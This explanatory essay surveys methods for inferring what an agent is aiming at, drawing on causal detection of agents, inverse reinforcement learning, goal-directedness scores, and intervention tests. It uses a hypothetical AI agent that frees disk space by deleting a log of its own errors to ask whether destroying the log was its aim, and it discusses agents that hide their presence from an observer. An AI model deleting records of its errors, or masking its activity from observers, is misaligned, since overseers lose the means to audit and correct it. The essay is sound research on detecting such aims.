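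If the weather and the heater were each set by a separate fair coin, they would be opposite on all four days with probability 1/16. The four-day record therefore suggests that they are dependent, but a longer record is needed to establish it. The graph W → T ← H has no arrow between weather and heater and no hidden common cause, so it implies that the two are independent. If the records show otherwise, then according to Compagno and Zennaro, either the graph is wrong and needs another arrow, or it is right about the room and an agent is setting the heater to influence the temperature.

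Their Proposition 2 generalizes this result to simple colliders. An observer can detect an agent that sets one of the two causes in response to their common effect, because the agent creates a dependence that the graph rules out. The observer must know the graph in advance to check the data against it.

Ordinary causal inference treats the same dependence as a source of bias. In the earlier example, the heater was on during 80% of bad days and 20% of good ones, so the researcher adjusted for the weather. Similarly, Compagno describes researchers who study education and salary and hold family status fixed because it may influence both. Adjusting for the weather is right when the question is what the heater does, but it removes the gap between 80% and 20%, which is the evidence of whether anyone is regulating the room.

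Questions about aims still require some adjustment for confounders. To test Compagno's hypothesis that people light fires for heat and not for light, an observer could check whether they light fewer fires when the room is already bright. Bright days also tend to be warm, so the observer should compare bright and dark days with the same temperature.

Compagno's advice on this is less clear in another example, where he asks whether people practise sport in order to win medals. He proposes comparing people who enter competitions with people who don't, while controlling for causes of both sport and medals, such as age, until practice is "approximately assigned at random". Taken literally, that condition would prevent practice from responding to medals or anything else. For the comparison to work, *access to competitions* must be as good as random among otherwise similar people. Athletes mostly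 choose whether to compete, and those who train for medals will choose to, so a change in practice when a season is cancelled would be better evidence than a difference between people who enrolled and people who didn't.

### Responding is not succeeding

Compagno and Zennaro tried agent detection on the simulated room from the previous section, with its two fair coins and an agent that runs the heater only if the room would otherwise be cold. That happens half the time in bad weather and never in good weather. So

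P(H* = 1 | bad weather) = 0.5 and P(H* = 1 | good weather) = 0,

where H* is the heater setting that the observer records.

This works out to a correlation of about −0.58 between good weather and the heater. Compagno and Zennaro sampled 10,000 days and applied a standard test of correlation with a 5% threshold. The test found weather and heater dependent when the agent was present and independent when it was absent. With a correlation this strong, a month of records would usually have been enough. (At that threshold, the test would also raise a false alarm in about one in twenty rooms without an agent.)

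The agent is easy to detect, but it is bad at its job.

| | Cold | Warm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days without the agent | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Share of days with the agent | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

The room is cold exactly as often as before, because the agent causes as many cold days as it prevents. The test detects that the heater setting responds to the temperature, but not whether the response does any good.

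An observer who relied on the 2023 table would conclude that this agent wanted to avoid heat, although Compagno and Zennaro wrote its rule to heat a cold room. The three kinds of day in its record are exactly those that "never hot" permits, and the cold days rule out "never cold". The mistake comes from the table's assumption that the agent always succeeds. That assumption is needed to infer an agent's goal from the states that occur, but not to detect an agent.

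A successful agent poses a different problem, because its actions may show almost no correlation with the variable it controls. In one of Kennaway's simulated control systems, the output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance and 0.002 with the controlled variable. An observer with only such records of a heater might well conclude that it doesn't warm the room. The better the agent, the more the observer has to know about the room from other sources, such as records made before the agent arrived.

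An observer who records the weather but misses some smaller influences on the temperature could still notice the regulation. Kennaway also ran a version where a tenth of the variance in the disturbance went unmeasured, and the output still had a correlation of −0.947 with the measured part.

### False alarms and hidden agents

Suppose the heater belongs to an office building whose boiler runs on a timer from October to April. The season influences both the weather and the heater, so the two are statistically dependent even though nobody is paying attention to the temperature. The dependence falsely suggests that someone is, and studying the weather and heater columns more closely wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a hidden common cause can reproduce any pattern between two recorded variables.

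The timer and the attentive occupant can produce the same records of weather and heater, so an observer can identify the presence of an agent only by assuming that there are no hidden common causes. Compagno and Zennaro make this assumption by requiring the background variables to be independent of one another. The inference to an agent rests mainly on this assumption, because an agent is the only explanation left for a dependence once the assumption has excluded every causal one.

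They suggest using agent detection in computer security, to find out whether someone is probing the services on a network, and in working out whether a language model is interacting with tools. But the time of day alone affects much of what happens on a network, so an analyst who found an unexpected correlation between two kinds of event would have to rule out many ordinary explanations before suspecting an agent.

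The test can also miss agents. Compagno and Zennaro discuss one that sets the heater at random, perhaps to hide its presence. This creates no dependence between weather and heater, but it may change how often the heater is on, and an observer who knows the old frequency could notice the shift. An agent that copied what the heater would have done anyway would leave no trace. They compare this case to an old philosophical puzzle about how an arm that drops differs from an arm that someone lowers at exactly the speed it would have fallen.

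The test also misses the lodger, although he isn't hiding. He keeps the heater on whatever the weather, so the heater and the weather are independent. This doesn't contradict Proposition 2, which covers rooms where the temperature is the heater's only effect. But real actions nearly always have other effects, and an agent aiming at one of those need not respond to the temperature.

Even in the simple room, the proposition also needs something like Faithfulness, to exclude exact cancellations. An odd agent might turn on the heater only when the room would otherwise be exactly warm. In bad weather, that happens when the heater would have been on by itself, and in good weather, when it would have been off. With a fair coin, these cases are equally likely, so the agent runs the heater equally often in both kinds of weather. Its action depends on the temperature every day, but the dependence on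 the weather cancels out. With a slightly biased coin, the frequencies would differ, which would reveal the agent.

Compagno and Zennaro suggest that methods of this kind might be "sound, although incomplete", meaning that an unexplained dependence is enough to flag an agent, but its absence doesn't rule one out. That seems fair, though the soundness depends on the graph being right. They leave for future work how to tell, from observation alone, which *effect* the agent was aiming at. They claim less on that point than Compagno did in 2023.

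### A policy that only reads the weather

Suppose we grant the observer a long and spotless record. The heater is on every bad day and off every good day, and the room is always warm. An agent that wants the room exactly warm would produce this record. So would a policy that follows the rule

H = 1 − W

and has no regard for the temperature. We can call such a policy a cue-follower: it responds to a signal that accompanied success in training, without regard to the effect of its action.

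Let p be the probability of good weather. Under either policy, the four variables (W, H, T, B) take the values (1, 0, 1, 0) with probability p and (0, 1, 1, 1) with probability 1 − p. Since the joint distribution is the same, so is every correlation and conditional probability, and observing more days would not help an observer tell the policies apart. The two policies would also earn the same reward in training if the reward depended only on these variables.

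Compagno himself drew this rival model in 2023, as a causal graph with an arrow from weather to heater. He replied that it differs from a model in which the heater depends on its intended effect. He is right, but the two models differ only in their predictions for days unlike those on record. To tell them apart, someone would have to change the temperature without changing the weather, or wait for that to happen.

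A different policy can also reproduce the behavior of an imperfect agent. The agent in the simulation runs the heater on half of the bad days and none of the good ones. A policy that tosses a coin on bad days to decide whether to run the heater, and leaves it off on good days, would produce the same data.

One might hope that a more sophisticated statistical method would break the tie. *Agents and Devices* (2018) proposes a Bayesian one. It sets up a mixture of possible agents and a mixture of possible devices, asks how probable each makes the observed behaviour, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent. For one goal-seeker and one cue-follower, the calculation is

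posterior odds = prior odds × P(record | goal-seeker) / P(record | cue-follower).

Given the weather, both policies choose the recorded heater settings with probability 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the observer's odds don't change. A preference for simple explanations might favor one policy, but that could easily be the cue-follower, since "do the opposite of the weather" is a very simple rule.

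Kenton and colleagues object more generally to methods that consider only what a system actually does, because these may count a system as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident, like the rock that happens to fit the pipe. They add that such methods can infer very little from a single yes-or-no decision, which provides hardly any behaviour for a hypothesis about goals to summarise.

Observation can do better if something else also affects the room's temperature, such as a crowd of guests that sometimes warms it by one step. On a bad day with guests, an agent that wants the room exactly warm leaves the heater off, while the cue-follower turns it on and makes the room hot. An observer can see this difference without running an experiment, by waiting for a bad day with guests.

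Kennaway makes the same point about controllers. He argues that they don't work by sensing disturbances and calculating how to offset them, because any disturbance they failed to sense would then go unopposed. If a heater keeps the room warm through parties, draughts and an oven left open, the weather can't be its only cue. It could also respond to the number of guests, and an observer can never rule out every such set of cues. But each new kind of disturbance the heater offsets makes it more likely that it is sensing the temperature itself.

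A thermostat senses the temperature too, and it would easily pass this test. As long as the heater warms the room, a thermostat and an occupant who wants warmth can produce the same record of behavior. They would act differently if the heater began to cool the room.

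## Inferring a reward function and predicting new behaviour

Machine-learning researchers usually study an agent's goals through inverse reinforcement learning, which doesn't involve reversing any causal arrows. They assume that the agent maximises some reward, infer that reward from its behaviour, and use it to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward to a policy. Inferring the reward would seem to settle what the agent is aiming at. For example, to learn whether someone runs a heater for the warmth or for the bill, a researcher would infer their reward function and check which of the two effects it rewards.

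The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward R for each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of a policy π is its expected total reward:

J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates a theorem, published by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, that a policy is optimal for a given reward exactly when no single departure from it, in any state, would raise the return. The condition for each departure is a linear inequality in the rewards, so a researcher who knows the policy and the environment can describe all the reward functions that fit, and there are always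 many.

### Effects that always occur together

Take the agent that frees disk space by deleting a log of its own errors. Let B be 1 on any step when space comes free and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 on any step when the log disappears. Suppose the log is the only file the agent can delete, and nothing else frees space. Then B and C are equal on every step, whatever the agent does. Write J_B for the return when the reward is B, and J_C for the return when it is C. For every policy π,

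J_B(π) = E[B₀ + γB₁ + γ²B₂ + …] = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] = J_C(π).

The two rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order. An agent that perfectly maximises one also perfectly maximises the other, and an agent that makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward will make the same mistakes under both. A researcher can't tell which reward the agent has from its behaviour on this server, however long they watch.

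The same is true of any mixture of the two rewards whose weights add up to 1. With a weight of 1 on the free space and 0 on the missing log, losing the log is a side effect to which the agent is indifferent. With weights of 0 and 1, the agent set out to destroy the log. With weights of 3 and −2, the agent would rather keep the log but accepts losing it to free the space. Any given policy earns the same return under all these weightings.

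Two effects can be indistinguishable even if they don't always coincide. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe a transformation that moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward constant. An agent that maximises expected return responds only to the average, so its behaviour can't distinguish B from C if they are equally likely after every action in every state. The transformation can also change the reward for impossible outcomes arbitrarily. On this server, freeing the space while keeping the log is impossible, so the agent's behaviour puts no limit on the reward for that outcome, which is the one that would show whether the log mattered.

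### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some ambiguities remain even when effects occur separately. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Amin and Singh regard these ambiguities as superficial. Rescaling only changes the units, and an agent with zero reward could do anything, so there is little reason to expect its behaviour to look purposeful.

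Reward shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward on each step. Over a whole history, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(first state), which no policy can influence. The optimal policies therefore stay the same, as Ng and colleagues proved in 1999.

For example, let Φ be 1 whenever the log is missing and 0 otherwise, and let γ be 0.9. The agent receives an extra 0.9 for deleting the log and loses 0.1 on every later step while the log is gone. After discounting, the later losses add up to exactly 0.9. An agent with this reward function therefore behaves just like one whose reward function ignores the log, even though only the first function rewards deleting it. A researcher should look at how much an effect adds to the total return, which is zero here, and not only at whether the inferred function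 attaches a reward to it.

If an agent sometimes chooses worse actions, the frequencies of its choices reveal how much better it finds one action than another, but they don't determine its reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, and so take every action with some positive probability. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining n numbers correspond to the value of being in each state, and the paper proves that any choice of these values is consistent with the observed policy. The policy alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent favours an action for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to.

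Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Skalse and colleagues group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the functions in a group lead to the same answer. A researcher who only wants to copy the agent on the same server can use either B or C, but the two functions imply opposite answers to whether the agent wanted the log gone. Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous object inherits its ambiguity, so a cleverer analysis of the same data wouldn't help.

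### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues also show that a researcher can recover the reward, up to a constant, by observing two policies optimised for the same reward, either under different discount factors or in environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Changing the discount factor changes how much future rewards count but not the immediate reward, so the researcher can separate the two. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for recovering the reward from two or three such policies.

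However, the researcher has to know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a toy problem with two experts in which every guess at the discount factors yielded a reward function that reproduced the experts' behaviour. About 40% of these functions did badly on new tasks.

A second discount factor wouldn't help with the log, because B and C are equal on every step and so have equal returns for any γ. The theorem recovers a number for each action in each state, so this doesn't contradict it. The researcher may learn that deleting the file is worth 1 to the agent, but not whether that is because of the space or because of the log.

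To separate them, the researcher needs an environment where one can happen without the other. Amin and Singh study an experimenter who can change the rules by which actions lead to states, and knows the agent will act optimally under any rules. Their method has two stages.

1. Pair up the states and give the agent a choice within each pair between staying where it is and moving to the other state. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst one.
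2. In each remaining state, offer the agent a choice between staying and a gamble between the best state and the worst. Adjust the odds until it is indifferent, which shows where the state lies between the two extremes.

The number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. On the server, the first stage could give the agent a choice between a full disk with no log and a disk with free space and the log intact. An agent that wants only the space would choose the disk with free space, and one that wants only the log gone would choose the full disk.

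An experimenter with less control may only be able to add walls to a maze. If an agent always takes the shortest path to square x, and this path passes through square y, we can't tell whether the agent also values y. Adding walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away can show that the agent sometimes prefers y. In simulations with 100 squares and a maximum reward of 10, the best estimate Amin and Singh could get from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

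These results rely on the kind of experiments that inference from behaviour was meant to replace, and on assumptions about the form of the reward. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, and Amin and Singh assume that it depends only on the state. If the reward can also depend on the next state, shaping remains possible however the experimenter changes the rules, because the added terms cancel along any path.

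### Irrational agents with opposite goals

So far we have assumed that the agent is rational, or irrational in a way the researcher knows. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. If p can be any planner, every reward function fits every policy, because p could produce the observed policy whatever the reward function.

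In particular, for any planner p there is an opposite planner −p, which does with R what p would do with −R. It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

Suppose one occupant wants a warm room and heats it sensibly, while another hates a warm room but always chooses whatever serves his wishes worst. They operate the heater in the same way and would do so in any other house, so watching them in more environments doesn't help tell them apart.

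Preferring the simpler explanation does not rule out the second occupant, absurd as it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, the second occupant is about as simple as the first, because their descriptions differ only by two minus signs. Other odd explanations are among the simplest possible. In one, the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever its policy does, and its planner takes the highest-reward action at each moment. A cue-follower that sets the heater opposite to the weather would then count as an agent whose goal is to set the heater opposite to the weather.

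They also argue that the explanation people would accept is more complicated than these, because it has to include the strength of each of the agent's biases. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and all their results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language.

People routinely judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as rational. They call these normative assumptions, and people can't get them from observation alone. A mild assumption is enough for many purposes, such as concluding that an agent that keeps a room warm through parties and open windows is probably not trying to make it cold. But this rules out only the opposite goal, and doesn't help to choose between two goals that a competent agent would pursue in the same way.

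An agent's beliefs add another unknown. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. Someone who switches on a heater when it is cold may want warmth and believe the device heats the room, or may want the room even colder and believe the device cools it.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

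*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how well a proposed goal predicts a system's behaviour. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

Agents can be more or less competent, so a goal corresponds to a whole family of predictions. For a single decision d in situation s, with utility function U, the family is

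π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d in s).

At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes more and more likely. The score compares the best prediction in this family with a random guess among the k options:

score = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/k)],

where the average runs over what the system actually does.

In the main example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it the rest of the time. The best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19 for wanting cheese. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

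But a mouse that always moved *away* from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues consider this reasonable, since consistent avoidance isn't accidental either. They suggest adding a sign to the score for anyone who wants to distinguish approach from avoidance.

Take the heater that is on every bad day and off every good day, with good and bad days equally common. A utility function that rewards an exactly warm room predicts every setting and scores 0.69. One that depends only on the bill is highest for the same setting in all weather, so it predicts no better than chance and scores 0. Like the heater records, the score can distinguish warmth from the bill but not the bill from the heater's hum. It is also the same for the cue-follower as for an occupant who wants warmth.

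An experiment on a 4-by-10 grid shows another way the score can mislead. An agent had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff, and MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When they searched instead for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true one did, and scored higher even though it described a narrower goal than the real one.

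MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their method. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can refer to the policy's own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. The method can only be used where it is possible to run different policies in the environment. It also measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations the agent encounters, so a goal that scores well may predict poorly elsewhere. They suggest that interventions might distinguish such spurious goals from true ones.

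Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that researchers can't measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system.

Some of their examples are weak. They argue that in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way as any to pursue cheese, so every mouse looks equally goal-directed. But they concede in a footnote that the score in this case is 0, which seems right for a mouse that can't affect whether it gets any cheese. They also imagine a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every option again has the same utility, so the formula predicts random choice for any β, and the score is 0 whatever the mouse does.

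Their point about detail is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, to eat it now or keep it for later, or just to stop being hungry. Whatever goal we describe, we can add a condition that was met every time the mouse succeeded. This is the same problem as with B and C, and no scoring formula removes it. But there may still be a fact about what the mouse wants. An experimenter can swap the cheese for another kind and see whether the mouse still runs to it. No experiment will settle every possible refinement of the goal, but a researcher who asks whether an agent wanted free space or a missing log only has to distinguish two hypotheses.

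Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about finding goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, but acknowledge that the result may reflect the kind of classifier they used. Sorting points into two classes is also very different from pursuing a goal. They recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations instead of measuring goals. A simulation would help show what an action was aimed at if it included situations where the agent could produce one candidate effect without the others.

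### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Suppose the researcher has solved all these problems and knows exactly what the agent wants. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* how well this knowledge predicts what the agent will do in a new situation. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its causal model of the world recommends, and that this model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the training environment. They call such an agent grounded.

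In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to maximise the number of patients who do well. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart directly.

| Type of patient | Blood pressure Z | Does well on treatment 0 | Does well on treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
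| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no |

In training, 40% of patients do well on treatment 0 and 60% on treatment 1, so the AI prefers treatment 1. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everyone. We can't tell which treatment the AI will choose for these patients.

The records show what happens at Z = 1 only for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. Both types do well on treatment 1, and one of them also does well on treatment 0. The records don't show how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were changed. With the second drug, the success rate could therefore be anything from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1, and anything from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. The AI's preference gap, which is the success rate it expects from treatment 1 minus that from treatment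 0, could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 or as high as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues construct two models that the AI might have learned, both of which reproduce the training data exactly. In one, treatment 1 helps 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 helps 20%. In the other, treatment 1 helps 40% and treatment 0 helps 80%. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0, although both have the same goal.

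Their Theorem 1 generalises this calculation. When an intervention sets some variables to known values, an observer can rule out a decision exactly when the worst result the data allow for some other decision is better than the best result they allow for this one. If no decision can be ruled out this way, each decision is the best choice under one model that fits all the data and is not the best choice under another.

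The theorem also shows when prediction is possible. Suppose a share q of patients had Z = 1 in training, and that all of them did well on treatment 1 and half did well on treatment 0, as in the example. The worst case for treatment 1 is then q, and the best case for treatment 0 is q/2 + (1 − q). Prediction is possible when q is more than two thirds, because treatment 1's worst case is then better than treatment 0's best case. In general, the old behaviour is more informative when the training environment is closer to the new one.

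Bellot and colleagues then change the assumptions. The table shows the limits they obtain for the same preference gap.

| What the observer can assume | Lowest possible gap | Highest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded, and the second drug sets Z to 1 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| As above, but the AI's beliefs about the training data may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 in total variation distance) | −0.55 | 0.88 |
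| As in the first row, but the AI pursues its own notion of a good outcome, which agrees with the real one in at least 90% of cases where the patient does well | −0.64 | 0.82 |
| The AI is grounded, and the share of patients with Z = 1 rises from 40% to 90% for unknown reasons | −0.55 | 1 |
| The AI is grounded and knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 | 1 |

In the last case, the observer can learn nothing about the new choice from the old behaviour. Bellot and colleagues prove this for any grounded agent that learns of a completely unspecified change. The same is true if the observer can assume nothing about how the agent's own notion of a good outcome relates to the real one. If the agent ignores small differences in utility, the observer can rule out a decision only when another beats it by a margin.

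The range narrows if the agent is grounded in several environments, or if the observer knows part of the causal graph, such as which variables have no hidden common cause.

They apply the same method to fairness. By their definition, an agent intends to be fair with respect to gender, for example, if its own model implies that changing a person's gender would not affect the expected utility of its decision. Any behaviour is consistent with perfect fairness in this sense, and also with a large degree of unfairness. An observer who sees only the agent's actions and their outcomes can therefore never show that it intends to be unfair, or that it comes close to being fair.

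These results also affect how we should interpret a surprising choice. A medical AI that wanted only to help its patients would still switch to treatment 0 for those on the second drug if it had learned the second model. Before treating the switch as evidence that the AI was pursuing something other than their health, an observer would have to find out what it believed the second drug would do.

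## Changing an effect to see whether the action changes

When two effects of an action always occur together, an experimenter can change one and leave the other alone. In 2024, Compagno worked out how to do this for people who practise sport. In his causal model, sport makes people lose weight, losing weight makes them fit, and being fit makes them live longer. On a separate branch of the graph, sport also wins them medals. Suppose we think people practise sport to be fit. Compagno suggests a way to rule out each of the other effects as their real aim.

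| Rival aim | Position in the graph | Intervention | What people do if fitness is the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living longer | Further along the chain | Make them smoke | Carry on |
| Losing weight | Between sport and fitness | Impose a diet without protein, so that they lose weight but don't get fit | Stop |
| Winning medals | On a parallel branch | Bar them from competitions | Carry on |

He calls the rivals confounding effects, by analogy with confounding causes, and he calls this kind of intervention "interference".

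Weight loss needs different treatment because it comes before fitness. If we kept people from losing weight, they couldn't get fit either, so they would give up sport whichever of the two they wanted. Compagno therefore blocks fitness and leaves weight loss alone. If people carry on, they weren't doing sport to be fit. If they stop, they wanted either fitness or something that fitness leads to, so we still have to test whether they wanted to live longer. (Someone who wants to be fit in order to live longer is aiming at both.)

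Smoking is a poor choice for that test because it shortens people's lives without stopping sport from lengthening them. A smoker may have even more reason to exercise. To rule out long life as the aim, an experimenter would have to make sport useless for living longer, just as a ban on competitions makes it useless for winning medals, however hard athletes train.

Compagno also describes a randomised version, in which an experimenter divides athletes into two groups, bars one from competing and compares how much each group practises. He denies that this is a causal experiment, because medals are an effect of practice rather than a cause of it.

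He is right about the direction of causation between practice and medals. But the experiment is still an ordinary causal one: the ban is the cause and the change in practice is the effect. In the two-layer graphs of Kenton and colleagues, the ban changes the mechanism by which medals depend on practice, and the athletes' policy responds to that mechanism. The experiment is unusual because we use it to draw a conclusion about the athletes' reasons.

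### A fork with two effects

Compagno and Zennaro state a formal version of this procedure, their Proposition 3, for an action with two effects that don't influence each other. In their example, smoking (S) causes pleasure (P) and lung damage (D). We know this graph and that an agent decides whether to smoke by responding to one of the two effects. We fix the lung damage at some value, let the agent act, and repeat with other values. Then we do the same with pleasure. According to the proposition, the agent's smoking will change only when we vary the effect it responds to.

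The proof relies on the structural final model, in which the observed smoking, S*, has only one arrow into it. That arrow comes from the effect the agent responds to, at the value it would have had without the agent. If that effect is pleasure, no directed path leads from lung damage to S*, so changing the damage can't change the smoking. The same argument works for any number of branches.

Compagno and Zennaro illustrate this with a simulation. Without the agent, a fair coin decides whether the person smokes, and

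P = 1 + 0.5S + U,

where U is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The agent then smokes if this pleasure would be above 1. When the coin says not to smoke, that requires U > 0, which has a probability of 0.5. When the coin says to smoke, it requires only U > −0.5, which has a probability of 0.691. So

P(S* = 1) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.691 ≈ 0.596.

| Intervention | Chance that the agent smokes |
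|---|---|
| None | 0.596 |
| Lung damage set to 0 | 0.596 |
| Pleasure set to 0 | 0 |
| Pleasure set to 2 | 1 |

Compagno and Zennaro ran the first three cases, which show that the agent responds to pleasure and not to lung damage. They didn't run the last one, where pleasure is fixed at 2, but the agent would always smoke, because its rule depends on pleasure being above 1. That is odd for someone who smokes for pleasure, since smoking adds no pleasure when the amount is fixed.

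The agent in their heater simulation does the reverse. It always runs the heater if we set the temperature to cold, and never if we set it to warm. Both agents pass the test in Proposition 3, so passing it doesn't show whether an agent is *seeking* the effect it responds to. Someone who only lights a cigarette when they are already in a good mood would behave like the simulated smoker, whatever their reason for smoking.

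Another problem with setting pleasure to 0 is that it removes more than the pleasurable effects of smoking, which is how Compagno and Zennaro describe it. In their model, even a non-smoker has an average pleasure of 1. To remove only what smoking contributes, we would delete the term 0.5S, which leaves P = 1 + U. The agent would then smoke with probability 0.5, down only slightly from 0.596. The rate drops to 0 under their intervention because it also takes away the pleasure the agent would have without smoking.

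The experimenter has to try values that could change the agent's choice. Setting pleasure first to 1.5 and then to 2 would reveal nothing, because the agent smokes in both cases. If the agent may have several reasons, the experimenter may also have to change effects in combination, and an action with 20 effects has more than a million combinations. Compagno and Zennaro acknowledge that testing them all isn't feasible for large systems.

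### Disturbing an effect

These tests also require someone to think of the right effect, which can be surprisingly hard. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed 102 volunteers a video of two people at a whiteboard, each holding a pen in one end of a knotted rubber band. As the person on the right moved their pen, the person on the left moved theirs too, and both pens left lines on the board. The volunteers had to guess what instruction the person on the left had received.

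None of them got it right. The instruction was to keep the knot over a dot in the middle of the board. Many volunteers thought the person was drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing, because that is what the lines looked like. In an online version, 26 of 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before gave the right answer. Telling people to watch the knot hardly helped. Five of 40 guessed correctly, compared with four of 39 who were told to watch the pen.

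The volunteers mistook a side effect for the aim, although they could see both. An experimenter could have found the aim by taking hold of the right-hand pen and moving it in new ways. The drawing would have changed every time, but the knot would have stayed where it was. Psychologists call this the Test for the Controlled Variable. *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, a paper on evaluating psychological therapies, describes how the experimenter guesses which variable the person is controlling, disturbs it, and sees whether the person cancels the disturbance. If the person doesn't, the experimenter tries another variable.

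This test shows both whether the action depends on the variable and whether it counteracts changes in the variable. Someone who wants the knot over the dot will pull it back from either side. The simulated heater agent also counteracts cold, though clumsily. The simulated smoker fails the test because a rise in its pleasure makes it smoke more, which raises its pleasure further.

A thermostat also passes this test. To distinguish it from an agent that runs the heater because of the heater's effect, we have to change that effect.

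### Guaranteeing the effect and cutting the link

Bringing about an action's effect by other means can make the action pointless. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use this idea to define intention. On their definition, an agent who chose one action over another intended to cause an outcome if the other action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

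In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

Suppose that on a cold day a warm room is worth 5 to the occupant and the electricity to heat it costs 2. Running the heater is then worth 5 − 2 = 3, and leaving it off is worth 0. If the room would be warm either way, leaving the heater off is worth 5, which is at least as good as 3, so warmth was an aim. If the occupant would have to pay the bill either way, leaving the heater off is worth −2, which is worse than 3, so the bill was not an aim.

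The full definition uses expected utilities and applies the guarantee only in circumstances where the agent was trying to cause the outcome. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommender system whose goal is to keep people watching, and a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The system achieves its goal on those occasions, but it doesn't intentionally cause this, because the user would have "watched" whatever it recommended.

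Calculating these utilities requires knowing what the agent wants, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. It uses what we can call the guarantee test, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent's policy changes. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses the best policy after every intervention and never prefers one policy to another without a strict gain. They concede that without such assumptions, anything that adapts may count as having intentions under the behavioural definition.

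A severing test makes the action pointless in a different way, by cutting the link from the action to the effect. For example, we could send the heater's hot air outside, so that it runs as usual but no longer warms the room. The test should cut only that link. If we unplugged the heater, an occupant who wanted warmth and a lodger who wanted to run up the bill would both stop using it, so we couldn't tell their aims apart.

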